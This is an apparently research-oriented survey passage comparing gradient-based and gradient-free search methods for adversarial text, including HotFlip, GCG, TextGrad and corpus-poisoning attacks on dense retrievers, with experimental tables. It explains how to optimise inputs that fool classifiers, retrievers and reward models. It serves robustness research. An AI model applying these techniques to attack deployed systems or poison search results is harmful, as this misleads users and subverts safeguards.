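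HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. After each edit, it runs the classifier forwards and backwards on the new text to recompute the gradient. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up their estimated effects. With a beam of ten texts and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, whereas testing every swap would take fifty million evaluations.

In the main experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories by topic. They kept ten texts in the beam and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. More than 90% of attacks made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong label. When the attack needed only 50% confidence, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average.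 The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the edited ones, so the wrong labels were classifier errors.

Training the classifier on HotFlip's edits also protected it against the attack, and did so better than training on perturbations that don't correspond to real text. HotFlip fooled the ordinary classifier on 98.2% of texts. Training on perturbed embeddings, the method of Miyato and colleagues, reduced this to 87.4%, and training on HotFlip's edits reduced it to 69.3%.

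HotFlip found far fewer errors when it replaced whole words in film reviews. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules they found only 41 successful edits of one or two words, covering 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label for a negative review.

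### Testing the best candidates

HotFlip chooses edits by their estimated change in loss, and in the two-token example these estimates are badly wrong. At token 0 the slope of the loss is −0.9, so the predicted change from switching to token 1 is −0.9, but the true change is +0.1. At token 1 the slope is 1.1, so the predicted change from switching to token 0 is −1.1, but the true change is −0.1. The estimates predict a large improvement in both directions, so a search that follows them will alternate between the two tokens indefinitely.

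Later methods use the estimate only to make a shortlist:

1. Run the evaluator forwards and backwards on the present text, and estimate the effect of the possible swaps.
2. Shortlist the swaps with the lowest estimates.
3. Run the evaluator on each shortlisted text to get its true loss.
4. Adopt the best of these texts if it beats the present one. Otherwise, keep the present text.

Starting from token 0, the search tests token 1, finds that the loss rises from 0.2025 to 0.3025, and rejects the swap. Starting from token 1, it tests token 0 and accepts the swap. The search now ends at token 0, the better token, from either start. The estimate exaggerates the improvement from the second swap elevenfold, but this does no harm because the search uses the estimate only to choose which token to test.

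Exact testing can't correct the opposite error, in which the estimate ranks a good swap too low for the shortlist. For the cubic loss from the discussion of straight-through, −0.1x + 0.9x² − 0.6x³, switching from token 1 to token 0 lowers the loss by 0.2, but the slope at token 1 predicts an increase of 0.1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, many other swaps would have better estimates, and the search would probably never test this one.

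Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known method of this kind. As *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes it, GCG shortlists the top-ranked tokens at every position, then tests a random batch of swaps drawn from all the shortlists. Because the batch is random, the search can try different swaps if it returns to the same text.

The table gives the cost of choosing one edit in a 20-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000.

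| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test every swap | 999,980 | 0 |
| Trust the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Test a shortlist of 100 | 101 | 1 |

Testing a shortlist of 100 swaps at each step takes about ten thousand times less computation than testing every swap, but the total can still be large. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, studied attacks on dense retrievers, which are search engines that turn queries and passages into vectors and score each passage by its dot product with the query. The attacks searched for a 50-token passage that scores highly for many unrelated queries. With 100 candidates per step and up to 5,000 steps, one search can test half a million passages, and the original code took about four hours.

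Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes on the same hardware, partly by processing candidates in batches and partly by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. Because the score is a dot product, a passage's average score over many queries equals its score for the average query, so a single gradient calculation can replace separate calculations for each query. Few other evaluators have a loss that allows this averaging.

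### How accurate is the ranking?

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of swaps with their true ranking, also for dense retrievers. The estimate put the best swap first 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. It is highly informative, since a random ordering of 32,500 tokens would put the best one in the top ten only about once in 3,250 tries. Still, a search that takes the top-ranked swap without testing others will miss the best one about nine times in ten, while testing the top ten will find it more often than not.

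In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the shortlist had a large effect. They changed up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia text to make it as improbable as possible to GPT-2. The average loss per token was 3.92 for the original text and 8.52 after random replacements. It was 8.91, hardly better than random, when the search considered only the gradient's first choice at each position, and 11.65 when the search tested 100 candidates per position. Each extra candidate added 0.22 to the loss between one and five candidates, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100, and Chan and colleagues used 50 for their main experiments.

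These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the gradient, because testing 50 random tokens and keeping the worst would also beat a single random replacement. Su and colleagues compared methods more fairly by giving each one 150 candidates per step. One method drew them at random. HotFlip took the 150 best-ranked tokens at one randomly chosen position. Their own method, AGGD, took the five best-ranked tokens at each of the passage's 30 positions. The table shows how often one optimised passage ranked in the top 20 of a 10,000-passage collection for new queries from the Natural Questions dataset.

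| Retriever | Random candidates | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR-nq | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

How much the gradient helps depends heavily on the model. Against ANCE, choosing candidates by gradient more than doubled the success rate, but against Contriever, random candidates did nearly as well. No method had much success against DPR-nq.

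Spreading the shortlist over all positions also helped, without extra evaluator runs. When Su and colleagues compared the three methods' candidates for the same passages, AGGD's set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%. If none of AGGD's candidates improves the passage, it moves on to the next five tokens at each position, whereas HotFlip may pick the same position again and retest the same 150 tokens.

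A Taylor approximation should be most accurate for replacements whose embeddings are close to that of the current token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that a language model can't repeat when asked. It looks for tokens that make the model's prediction as uncertain as possible, applying the linear estimate only to the current token's 32 nearest neighbours and then testing the best eight. Widening the neighbourhood generally reduced the number of glitch tokens found in the first 1,000 tests, which the researchers attribute to the approximation getting worse with distance. Another explanation is that glitch tokens tend to cluster together, so a search that stays close to one would find others even with a poor estimate.

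### ADAPT

Feature visualisation is a demanding test for swap searches because some features respond only to a few particular tokens. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) ran such a test on Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation measures how strongly the vector contains it. The loss was the negative of the chosen feature's activation.

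The researchers compared four methods on 486 features, 81 from each of six layers. GCG optimised six ten-token texts separately and reported the best. BEAST, a beam search without gradients, built texts from left to right by adding tokens that the model itself considered likely. EPO, an evolutionary method, combined gradient-guided swaps with insertions, deletions and swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and kept a range of texts from fluent to strongly activating. The fourth method was their own hybrid, ADAPT, which works as follows:

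1. Run three independent beam searches from single tokens. Each extends its texts by adding likely tokens at the end or inserting them in the middle.
2. Carry the ten best texts forward, and keep a record of which beam search produced each one.
3. At each of 25 steps, choose at random between two kinds of edit, with equal probability. One kind swaps in a token from the 512 with the best gradient estimates. The other swaps in a token that the model considers likely, which needs no backward pass.
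4. Run the model on 32 candidates for each text to get their true activations.
5. Reserve two places for the best texts from each beam search, and award the remaining places to the candidates that improved most on their group's previous best.

The insertions in the first stage matter because the search measures activation at the last token. If a feature responds only to the word "foo", a search that can only append tokens has to keep appending "foo", even when changing the earlier words might work better. The reserved places in the last stage prevent small variations on one successful text from displacing all the others.

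The table shows the percentage of features for which the method in the row reached a higher activation than the method in the column.

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

GCG's lead over beam search came from the model's early layers, and beam search was slightly better in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features, which helps explain why ADAPT, a hybrid of the two, did better than either. However, the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of ADAPT's lead came from better starting texts, the mixture of edits or the reserved places.

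Cardoso and colleagues also tested the linear estimate by replaying earlier searches for 50 features and trying new swaps drawn from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over those ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. This agrees with the retrieval result, because Su and colleagues looked only for the single best swap. The estimate seems fairly good at finding large gains but poor at ordering small ones.

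The ranking is still somewhat informative, even though improvements were spread evenly within the shortlist. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the 1,024 best-ranked ones are the top 0.4%. When the researchers drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked tokens included more improvements. Swaps drawn from the model's own predictions showed that the gradient also makes a systematic error. It ranked some tokens that raised the activation near the bottom, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. A search guided only by the gradient would almost never test them, which is a reason to combine gradient-guided swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions.

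### Starting texts, luck and fluency

Even a perfect ranking of single swaps wouldn't guarantee a good final text, because the search can reach a text that no single swap improves. Cardoso and colleagues tested how GCG's results depend on the starting text and on which swaps it samples. For each of 50 features, most of them hard, they ran GCG three times from text generated by the model and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same starting text typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. The model-generated start did better in 62% of comparisons.

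Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in retrieval. Against Contriever, the success rate of a single passage from their faster search averaged 73.1% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. They attribute the variation to the random starting passages. With ten passages, the average rose to 96.9% and the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. If a search needs only one success, several short runs from different starts may therefore be a better use of compute than one long run.

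GCG's texts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Cardoso and colleagues tried penalising improbable text at four strengths, and the stronger penalties lowered activations across the whole set of features. A penalty might have been expected to help by steering the search away from strange regions where it gets stuck. ADAPT includes a fluency penalty but phases it in gradually so that it has little effect early in the search.

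The penalty didn't make the results easier to understand either. Three raters, one of them a study author, judged how clearly the optimised texts showed what each of 60 features responds to. GCG's texts were no clearer with a moderate penalty than without one, and ADAPT's were clearer than both. Texts with higher activation tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG. These results don't carry over to attacks on a sentiment classifier, where, unlike in feature visualisation, the text has a correct label to preserve and must be readable for that label to mean anything.

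### Searching without gradients

If the evaluator returns only scores, the search can't use gradients to choose candidates, so it usually limits replacements to a short list for each word, such as its synonyms. Suppose a review has 100 words with 15 possible replacements each. A greedy search tests all 1,500 single changes, adopts the best one and repeats, so making 20 changes takes nearly 30,000 evaluations.

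Ranking the words by importance first, as in Yang and colleagues' Greedy Attack, takes far fewer evaluations. The ranking takes 100, and finding the best replacement for each word in turn takes at most 1,500 more. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both work this way. GBDA narrowly beat them when it had access only to labels.

Beam search instead uses more evaluations to avoid committing to one text too early. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that greedy search is a beam search that keeps one text.

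A genetic algorithm starts with many randomly edited copies of the original text. It then repeatedly picks pairs of parents, favouring those with better scores, and combines them into new texts with further edits. The survey describes two ways to combine parents: taking each word at random from either parent, or joining the beginning of one to the end of the other. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that implements these searches, also offers particle swarm optimisation. In this method, a group of texts moves through the space of possible edits, and each text's movement depends on what the group has found so far.

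The more elaborate searches aren't necessarily better. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared them at different query budgets on Yelp reviews and short film reviews. Importance ranking did best within the first few queries, but greedy and beam search eventually overtook it. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind. Widening the beam also helped little. In one set of attacks on a BERT classifier, doubling the beam from four texts to eight raised the success rate from 80.6% to 81.2% and the average number of queries from 392 to 632.

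A search that tests actual replacements can also use a gradient to choose which words to replace. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, select the five words whose embeddings have the largest gradients, then test combinations of replacements for them. The table compares this method with a greedy search that uses only scores and with a method that relies on the linear estimate. All three could change up to 20% of the words, and all targeted a convolutional network, which processes text through a sliding window of a few words.

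| Task | Linear estimate only | Greedy search | Gradient picks the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp sentiment | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method took about a quarter of the greedy search's time. Its lead may be partly because the classifier, unusually, randomly switched off 5% of its units during testing, which made the score slightly noisy. Lei and colleagues point out that the effect of changing five words at once is easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of changing one.

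### Estimating a gradient from random directions

Scores can also approximate the gradient itself. Let e be the list of all the embedding values in the text, and let u be a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from the standard normal distribution. The estimate is

[f(e + σu) − f(e − σu)] / (2σ) · u,

where σ is a small step size. The fraction measures the slope of the loss in the direction u. For small σ, the average over many random directions is the true gradient with respect to the embeddings.

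Averaging gradient estimates from n directions leaves an error about √(d/n) times the length of the gradient, where d is the number of embedding values. A 20-token text with 768 values per token has d = 15,360, so getting the error down to the length of the gradient takes about 15,000 directions, or 30,000 evaluations, whereas a single backward pass gives the exact gradient.

This method also needs an evaluator that accepts arbitrary vectors in place of words, and anyone with that access can usually run a backward pass. If the evaluator accepts only text, the search has to round e + σu to real tokens. A small step then rounds back to the original text, so the estimate is zero.

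Even without noise, the result is only a slope. In the two-token example, (f(σ) − f(−σ)) / (2σ) is −0.9 for every σ, the same misleading value the backward pass gives at token 0. Comparing f(1) with f(0) gives the correct +0.1, but that requires testing the swap itself.

### When does greedy search come with a guarantee?

Finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every classifier. Lei and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, which are normally among the easiest functions to optimise. But greedy search is guaranteed to come fairly close to the best set if the edits have diminishing returns.

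To state the condition, let G(S) be the largest increase in the wrong label's score that is possible by changing only the words at the positions in a set S. Adding a position to S can never lower G, because the search may leave that word unchanged. G is submodular if adding a position to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

G(A + i) − G(A) ≥ G(B + i) − G(B), whenever B contains A and i is outside B.

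Suppose the best set of m positions achieves an increase of G*, and the greedy search has reached G so far. Adding all m of the best positions to the present set would bring the total to at least G*, a further increase of at least G* − G. Under diminishing returns, the m separate increases must add up to at least as much, so at least one position offers (G* − G)/m or more. The greedy search picks the position with the largest increase, so each step removes at least 1/m of the remaining shortfall. After m steps the shortfall is at most

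(1 − 1/m)ᵐ · G* < G*/e.

The greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase, and at least 67% with five edits.

This may not be enough to change a label. If the best five-word edit raises the wrong label's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the guaranteed probability is only 0.44. The 63% guarantee also doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary greedy search, which fixes each replacement before choosing the next. The theorem uses the exact value of G(S), and calculating that requires testing every combination of replacements at the chosen positions.

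Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, where the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any of the network's filter values. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover the recurrent classifier in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units.

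Large transformers may not satisfy the condition either, because their attention layers combine information from different positions, so two edits together can raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a story mentions "Main Road", and a topic classifier strongly associates "Wall Street" with business. Changing only "Main" to "Wall" or only "Road" to "Street" might raise the business score by 0.05, while making both changes might raise it by 0.6. The second edit then adds 0.55 after the first but only 0.05 on its own, so returns increase instead of diminishing.

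A greedy search would pass over both edits if any other single change raised the score by more than 0.05. The linear estimate has the same weakness because it predicts each swap's effect with every other token held fixed. A beam search can find the pair if its beam is wide enough to keep "Wall Road" for one more step, and a genetic algorithm can find it by combining a text containing "Wall" with one containing "Street". Lei and colleagues' method can find it directly, but only if both words are among the five with the largest gradients.

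## Which estimator works best on the same task?

No family of methods performs best on every task, and few experiments compare the families on equal terms. The families differ in the access they need to the evaluator, how they use computation and the kinds of error they make, as the table shows for one step of a search.

| Family | Access | Evaluator runs per step | Bias | Main source of variance | Scores real tokens? | Memory |
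|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function, leave-one-out | scores | 2 or more forward | none | tokens drawn at other positions | yes | one forward pass |
| Gumbel-softmax relaxation | weights | 1 forward and 1 backward per sample | scores of mixtures, worse at high temperature | Gumbel noise, worse at low temperature | only after rounding | activations, plus a weight for every token at every position |
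| Straight-through | weights | 1 forward and 1 backward per sample | curvature between tokens | tokens drawn | yes | as for the relaxation, more for Gumbel-Rao |
| Coordinate gradient with a shortlist | weights | 1 backward, about 100 forward | curvature can keep good swaps off the shortlist | starting text, choice of candidates | yes | activations, plus one estimate per swap |
| Gradient-free search | scores | tens to thousands forward | no gradient estimate | starting text, random edits | yes | one forward pass |

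Computing gradients takes more memory than scoring because the backward pass needs the evaluator's activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. A graphics card may have enough memory to score texts with a large judge but not to compute gradients through it, so even someone who has the judge's weights may have to use a score-only method.

The best choice also depends on how concentrated the token probabilities are. *Soft-Di[M]O* describes REINFORCE's variance as prohibitive for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and instead feeds the evaluator the average token embedding, weighted by the generator's probabilities, without Gumbel noise. The study argues that this suits generators that put nearly all the probability on one token at each position, because the average is then close to a real token's embedding. A search that starts with 98% of the probability on the original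 text has similarly concentrated probabilities, at least for its first few steps.

### GRADE: four ways to train one generator

Nel's GRADE study compares a relaxation, a straight-through estimator and two score-function estimators on the same text task. The generator, Qwen3-4B, received the first sentence or two of an IMDB film review and had to write up to 64 more tokens with positive sentiment. The reward model was also Qwen3-4B, with a small classifier on top, so it shared the generator's vocabulary, as a relaxation requires. Nel trained the classifier on 5,000 reviews, and it labelled more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly.

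Each method trained the generator for 250 steps, with 16 continuations per step. The test used openings from 25,000 other reviews.

| Method | Test reward | Reward late in training | Reported gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 | about 0.75 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | about 0.55 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| Pure Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | about 0.35 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
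| PPO | 0.510 | about 0.50 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

Straight-through has a large lead, but the settings put the other estimators at a disadvantage. The temperature was supposed to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. At that temperature, three tokens with noisy values of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, which is far from a one-hot vector. The pure relaxation therefore optimised heavily blended text throughout the run. Its reward was about 0.35 on these mixtures in training and 0.590 on real tokens in the test. Straight-through used the same temperature, but only in its backward pass.

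All four methods used the same learning rate, which may have been too low for REINFORCE, since its generator barely moved from the original model. REINFORCE also took half as long as straight-through, so an equal time budget would have allowed it twice as many steps. Its baseline was a single running average for all openings, which added noise because some openings make a positive continuation much easier than others. Sampling several continuations of each opening and using a leave-one-out baseline would have removed that noise. Nel gives no score for the untrained generator, so it's unclear how much REINFORCE, PPO and the pure relaxation improved it, if at all.

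With 25,000 test openings, the standard error of each average reward is only about 0.002, so these four trained generators really do differ. But Nel reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear whether the same differences would appear if the training were repeated. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, where successive steps share most of their history and aren't independent. Those tests found no significant difference between PPO and REINFORCE, even though their test rewards differ by 0.107.

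### Does a relaxation always have lower variance?

Nel attributes straight-through's success to its low gradient variance, but calls the same figures variances in the results table and standard deviations in the text, which makes them hard to interpret. Nel reports that REINFORCE's figure is more than 14 times straight-through's. If these are standard deviations, the ratio of the variances is about 200.

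Comparing variances alone does not account for the size of the gradient. Halving every estimate divides its variance by four without making its direction more accurate. The optimiser in this experiment, AdamW, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which largely cancels this change of scale. A more useful statistic would be the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

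Nel also states a general proposition that, under "mild regularity conditions", the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than REINFORCE, and that the two variances are equal only if the generator always produces the same text. The study's results contradict this for the pure relaxation, whose reported variance is more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE. Nel attributes the high variance to the mismatch between soft and hard tokens, but the proposition is about the pure relaxation, which uses soft tokens.

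A two-token example shows that the proposition is false. Let the loss be sin(2πx), where x is again the weight on token 1. The loss is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so the tokens are equally good and the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, REINFORCE returns exactly 0 on every draw. The relaxation returns

2π · cos(2πx) · x(1 − x)/λ,

which depends on the loss between the tokens. At p = 0.5 and temperature 1, this estimate has a mean of −0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.73. It is noisier than REINFORCE, and it pushes the search towards token 1 for no reason. Regularity conditions don't rule this example out, since a sine wave is as smooth as a function can be.

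At p = 0.5, plain straight-through returns 2π · p(1 − p) = 1.57 on every draw, so it has no variance. It still pushes towards token 0 just as pointlessly.

The proof sketch assumes what it needs to prove, that a smooth reward gives the relaxation lower variance. REINFORCE's variance depends on the losses of real texts, whereas the relaxation's depends on how steep the loss is on mixtures, and neither limits the other. With a loss of 100 + 0.1x at p = 0.5, REINFORCE without a baseline has a standard deviation of about 50, and the relaxation has one of 0.0075. Subtracting the mean loss reduces REINFORCE's standard deviation to zero, which reverses the order again.

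### Did a higher reward mean better text?

GRADE's results don't show whether the reward model scores the generated text correctly. The study didn't measure fluency or repetition or collect human ratings, and its test reward comes from the same reward model used in training. Testing on new openings shows whether the generator's behaviour carries over to other reviews, but a generator that wrote "wonderful" 64 times might still score well on every opening. The reward model's accuracy of over 90% was measured on reviews written by people, and optimised text can look very different.

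There is some evidence that the straight-through generator's text changed a great deal. The training objective penalised the generator by 0.1 times its KL divergence from the original model, which is the average log-ratio between the trained and original models' probabilities for text the trained generator writes. The straight-through generator's divergence was about 10 to 12. At 10, its continuations are typically about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the original.

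At that level the penalty is 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than the straight-through generator's average reward. Subtracting it from the test reward leaves between −0.24 and −0.44, while REINFORCE, with a KL divergence near zero, keeps about 0.62. On these figures, REINFORCE did better on the objective that all the methods were supposed to optimise, and straight-through did better only on the reward. Someone searching for a reward model's mistakes may prefer straight-through's result, but would still have to read the continuations to see whether they contain any.

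### Projected gradients against earlier attacks

Text classifiers allow a broader comparison. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, adapted projected gradient descent, the standard way of attacking image classifiers, to text. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model proposes likely replacements for each word. Filters remove antonyms, common function words and fragments of words.
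2. Each position gets a probability of being edited, and each replacement gets a probability of being used.
3. The attack draws 20 real texts from these probabilities, runs the classifier forwards and backwards on each, and averages the gradients. This is close to a straight-through estimate.
4. It takes a step and projects the result back to valid probabilities, keeping the expected number of edits within a quarter of the text's word count.
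5. After 20 steps, it draws 20 more texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, the search restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times.

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with seven other attacks on five datasets and three types of classifier. TextGrad had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations, although they tested GBDA only against BERT.

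Two of the rivals used the same method of proposing replacements, which helps to isolate the effect of the search. On SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, HotFlip fooled BERT on 56.1% of texts, a greedy search on 87.8% and TextGrad on 93.5%. Against RoBERTa, a larger classifier, the figures were 23.3%, 91.1% and 96.5%. The linear estimate alone therefore did much worse than testing actual edits, as in Lei and colleagues' experiments, but gradients averaged over many real texts did better than either.

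TextGrad's restarts account for much of its lead. The table gives success rates against BERT. The task in MNLI and RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI it is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset | Best other attack | TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% (greedy) | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 93.4% (GBDA) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
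| RTE | 68.2% (GBDA) | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 68.0% (greedy) | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| AG News | 74.7% (BBA) | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

Without restarts, TextGrad beats the best rival on only one dataset. One run of TextGrad takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes, and ten restarts can raise each figure to 4,400. The score-only attacks had a limit of 2,000 queries. On SST-2, TextGrad averaged 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 11.4 for GBDA and 1.0 to 1.7 for the three fastest score-only attacks.

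The results for GBDA show how much settings matter. Guo and colleagues' own results on AG News amount to a success rate of about 97%, compared with 70.3% in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Hou and colleagues gave the similarity penalty a high weight on that dataset because GBDA's texts were very poor at lower weights. The two studies may also have used different BERT classifiers and test texts.

Most of the successes may not have been classifier errors. Hou and colleagues picked SST-2 reviews on which both TextGrad and BAE-R, a score-only attack, had succeeded, and four people labelled 100 texts altered by each attack. The annotators judged that only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.8% of BAE-R's kept their original label. SST-2 has two labels, so the annotators agreed with the classifier's new answer more often than with its old one, despite the limits on edits and TextGrad's filter for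 antonyms.

### Recovering a known input

Input recovery avoids the problem of labels because the right answer is the hidden text that produced the model's output. A text that reproduces the output exists, so a high final loss means the search failed to find it.

Skapars and colleagues used this task to compare five white-box methods. Their own method, SODA, is a relaxation without Gumbel noise. It applies softmax at a temperature of 0.05 to one adjustable number for each possible token at each position. At every step, it rounds the mixture to real tokens and stops if they reproduce the output. PEZ is a straight-through estimator in embedding space that computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens and uses it to update the continuous embeddings. PIA optimises embeddings and then tries single-token replacements from left to right. ARCA is related to GCG but works from left to right and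 averages gradients over several random substitutions.

The test used 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens and a small model trained on children's stories. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each method recovered exactly.

| Method | From all logits of one output token | From the text of 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
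| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Skapars and colleagues made a more careful comparison than GRADE's. They tuned every method on a separate set of 1,000 inputs and gave GCG and ARCA enough candidates and steps (about 490,000 forward passes) to match SODA's worst-case running time.

SODA's advantage came from the details of its optimiser rather than the relaxation itself. Without its other features, its success rate fell to 23.4%, no better than the 24.6% for ordinary gradient descent on embeddings. Removing only the decay, which multiplies all the adjustable numbers by 0.9 after each step, cut the rate to 20.0%. The decay probably makes it easier for the search to switch tokens, which is otherwise hard because softmax is nearly flat once one token has almost all the weight. Removing the periodic resets, which clear the optimiser's memory and sometimes restart the whole search,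 cut the rate to 44.2%. Restoring a standard correction in the optimiser's early steps cut it to 45.5%. Each of these three changes made more difference than the gap between PIA and GCG.

SODA's advantage may not carry over to a classifier or reward model. The logits give the search 50,257 numbers to match, while an evaluator usually returns one or a few. With only output text, every method did badly and GCG overtook PEZ and PIA. Exact recovery is also stricter than a search for errors, where many different texts would do. From the logits, PEZ recovered more complete inputs than GCG, but GCG got more individual tokens right (29.1% against 17.7%). SODA also did worse on longer inputs, recovering every three-token input and 98.5% of five-token ones, but only 13.6% of ten-token ones.

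An easier version of the task shows the value of testing real tokens often. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover a ten-token text from GPT-2's final internal vector at each position. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the search can recover one token at a time. Their method optimises an embedding without rounding it, then tests the nearest real tokens in order of distance. They compared it with SIPIT, an existing method that rounds to a real token and tests it at every step.

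On the same 100 texts, Słowikowski and Majewski's method with standard settings recovered 73% exactly, at 17.8 seconds per token. Doubling the number of steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 96%, at 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered all 100 and took only 0.65 seconds per token because it stops as soon as a tested token matches. The 10,000 tokens are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the slower method's accuracy comes partly from brute-force search. Brute-force search works when tokens can be recovered one by one, but not when a classifier's score depends on all of them together.

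The slower method's failures are easy to detect from the loss on the chosen real tokens, which stays around 10⁻¹¹ for a correct recovery and is about ten orders of magnitude higher by the end of a text with a mistake. The loss on the optimised embedding is less informative, because the optimisation can converge to a point whose nearest token is wrong.

### Steering a diffusion model

*VGAS* tests both main types of estimator on the same rewards, but on DNA, proteins and small molecules rather than text. For DNA and proteins, the generator is a masked diffusion model, which starts with every position blank and fills in a few at a time. At each step, the method adjusts the token probabilities using an estimate of the reward's gradient. It uses Gumbel-Rao for differentiable rewards and leave-one-out for others. It also keeps 20 partly finished sequences, copying those whose predicted reward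 is improving and dropping others.

Before the selection stage, estimators that used the reward's gradient scored clearly higher. On DNA, where the reward is predicted gene-enhancing activity, straight-through Gumbel-softmax scored 6.21 and Gumbel-Rao 6.35, while a score-function estimate with group normalisation scored 4.86. Selection then added more than the improved estimators did, bringing the final scores to 7.33 with Gumbel-Rao and 6.96 with a leave-one-out score-function estimate, which used about twice as many reward evaluations. Leave-one-out beat Gumbel-Rao on five of six molecular properties, but it used three and a half times as many evaluations on that task.

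The benefits of lower-variance estimators are less certain when selection is on. For proteins, Gumbel-Rao with eight noise samples scored 1.285, and the simpler straight-through estimate scored 1.243. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.163 and 0.070, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, more than twice the difference of 0.042.

The evidence for leave-one-out is also mixed. Using it in place of group normalisation raised the DNA score from 6.61 to 6.96. But when the selection stage also used a leave-one-out baseline, the same change lowered the score from 6.82 to 6.66. According to the study's theory, the baseline in the selection stage should make almost no difference, so the two comparisons are nearly repeats of one experiment. The average gain across them is about 0.09.

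Unlike GRADE, the study checks its DNA results with a second model, not used in the search, that predicts whether the DNA would be accessible in a cell. Of the Gumbel-Rao version's sequences, 99.1% passed, compared with 83.8% for straight-through without selection, so the higher reward didn't come only from exploiting errors in the reward model. However, selection at every step left only 49% of the sequences distinct, which is a drawback for anyone who wants many different examples.

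The results may not extend to language, because a language model's vocabulary is thousands of times larger than DNA's four letters or the twenty amino acids that make up proteins.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Different estimators use different amounts of compute per step. A backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a straight-through step with ten samples takes the equivalent of roughly 30 forward passes, and a swap step with a shortlist of 100 takes about 103. A budget of 10,000 forward passes therefore allows about 330 straight-through steps or 97 swap steps. With score-only methods, the user may instead have to pay per query, in which case the number of queries is the better measure. It's best to plot success against the budget, since the ranking of the methods can change as the budget grows.

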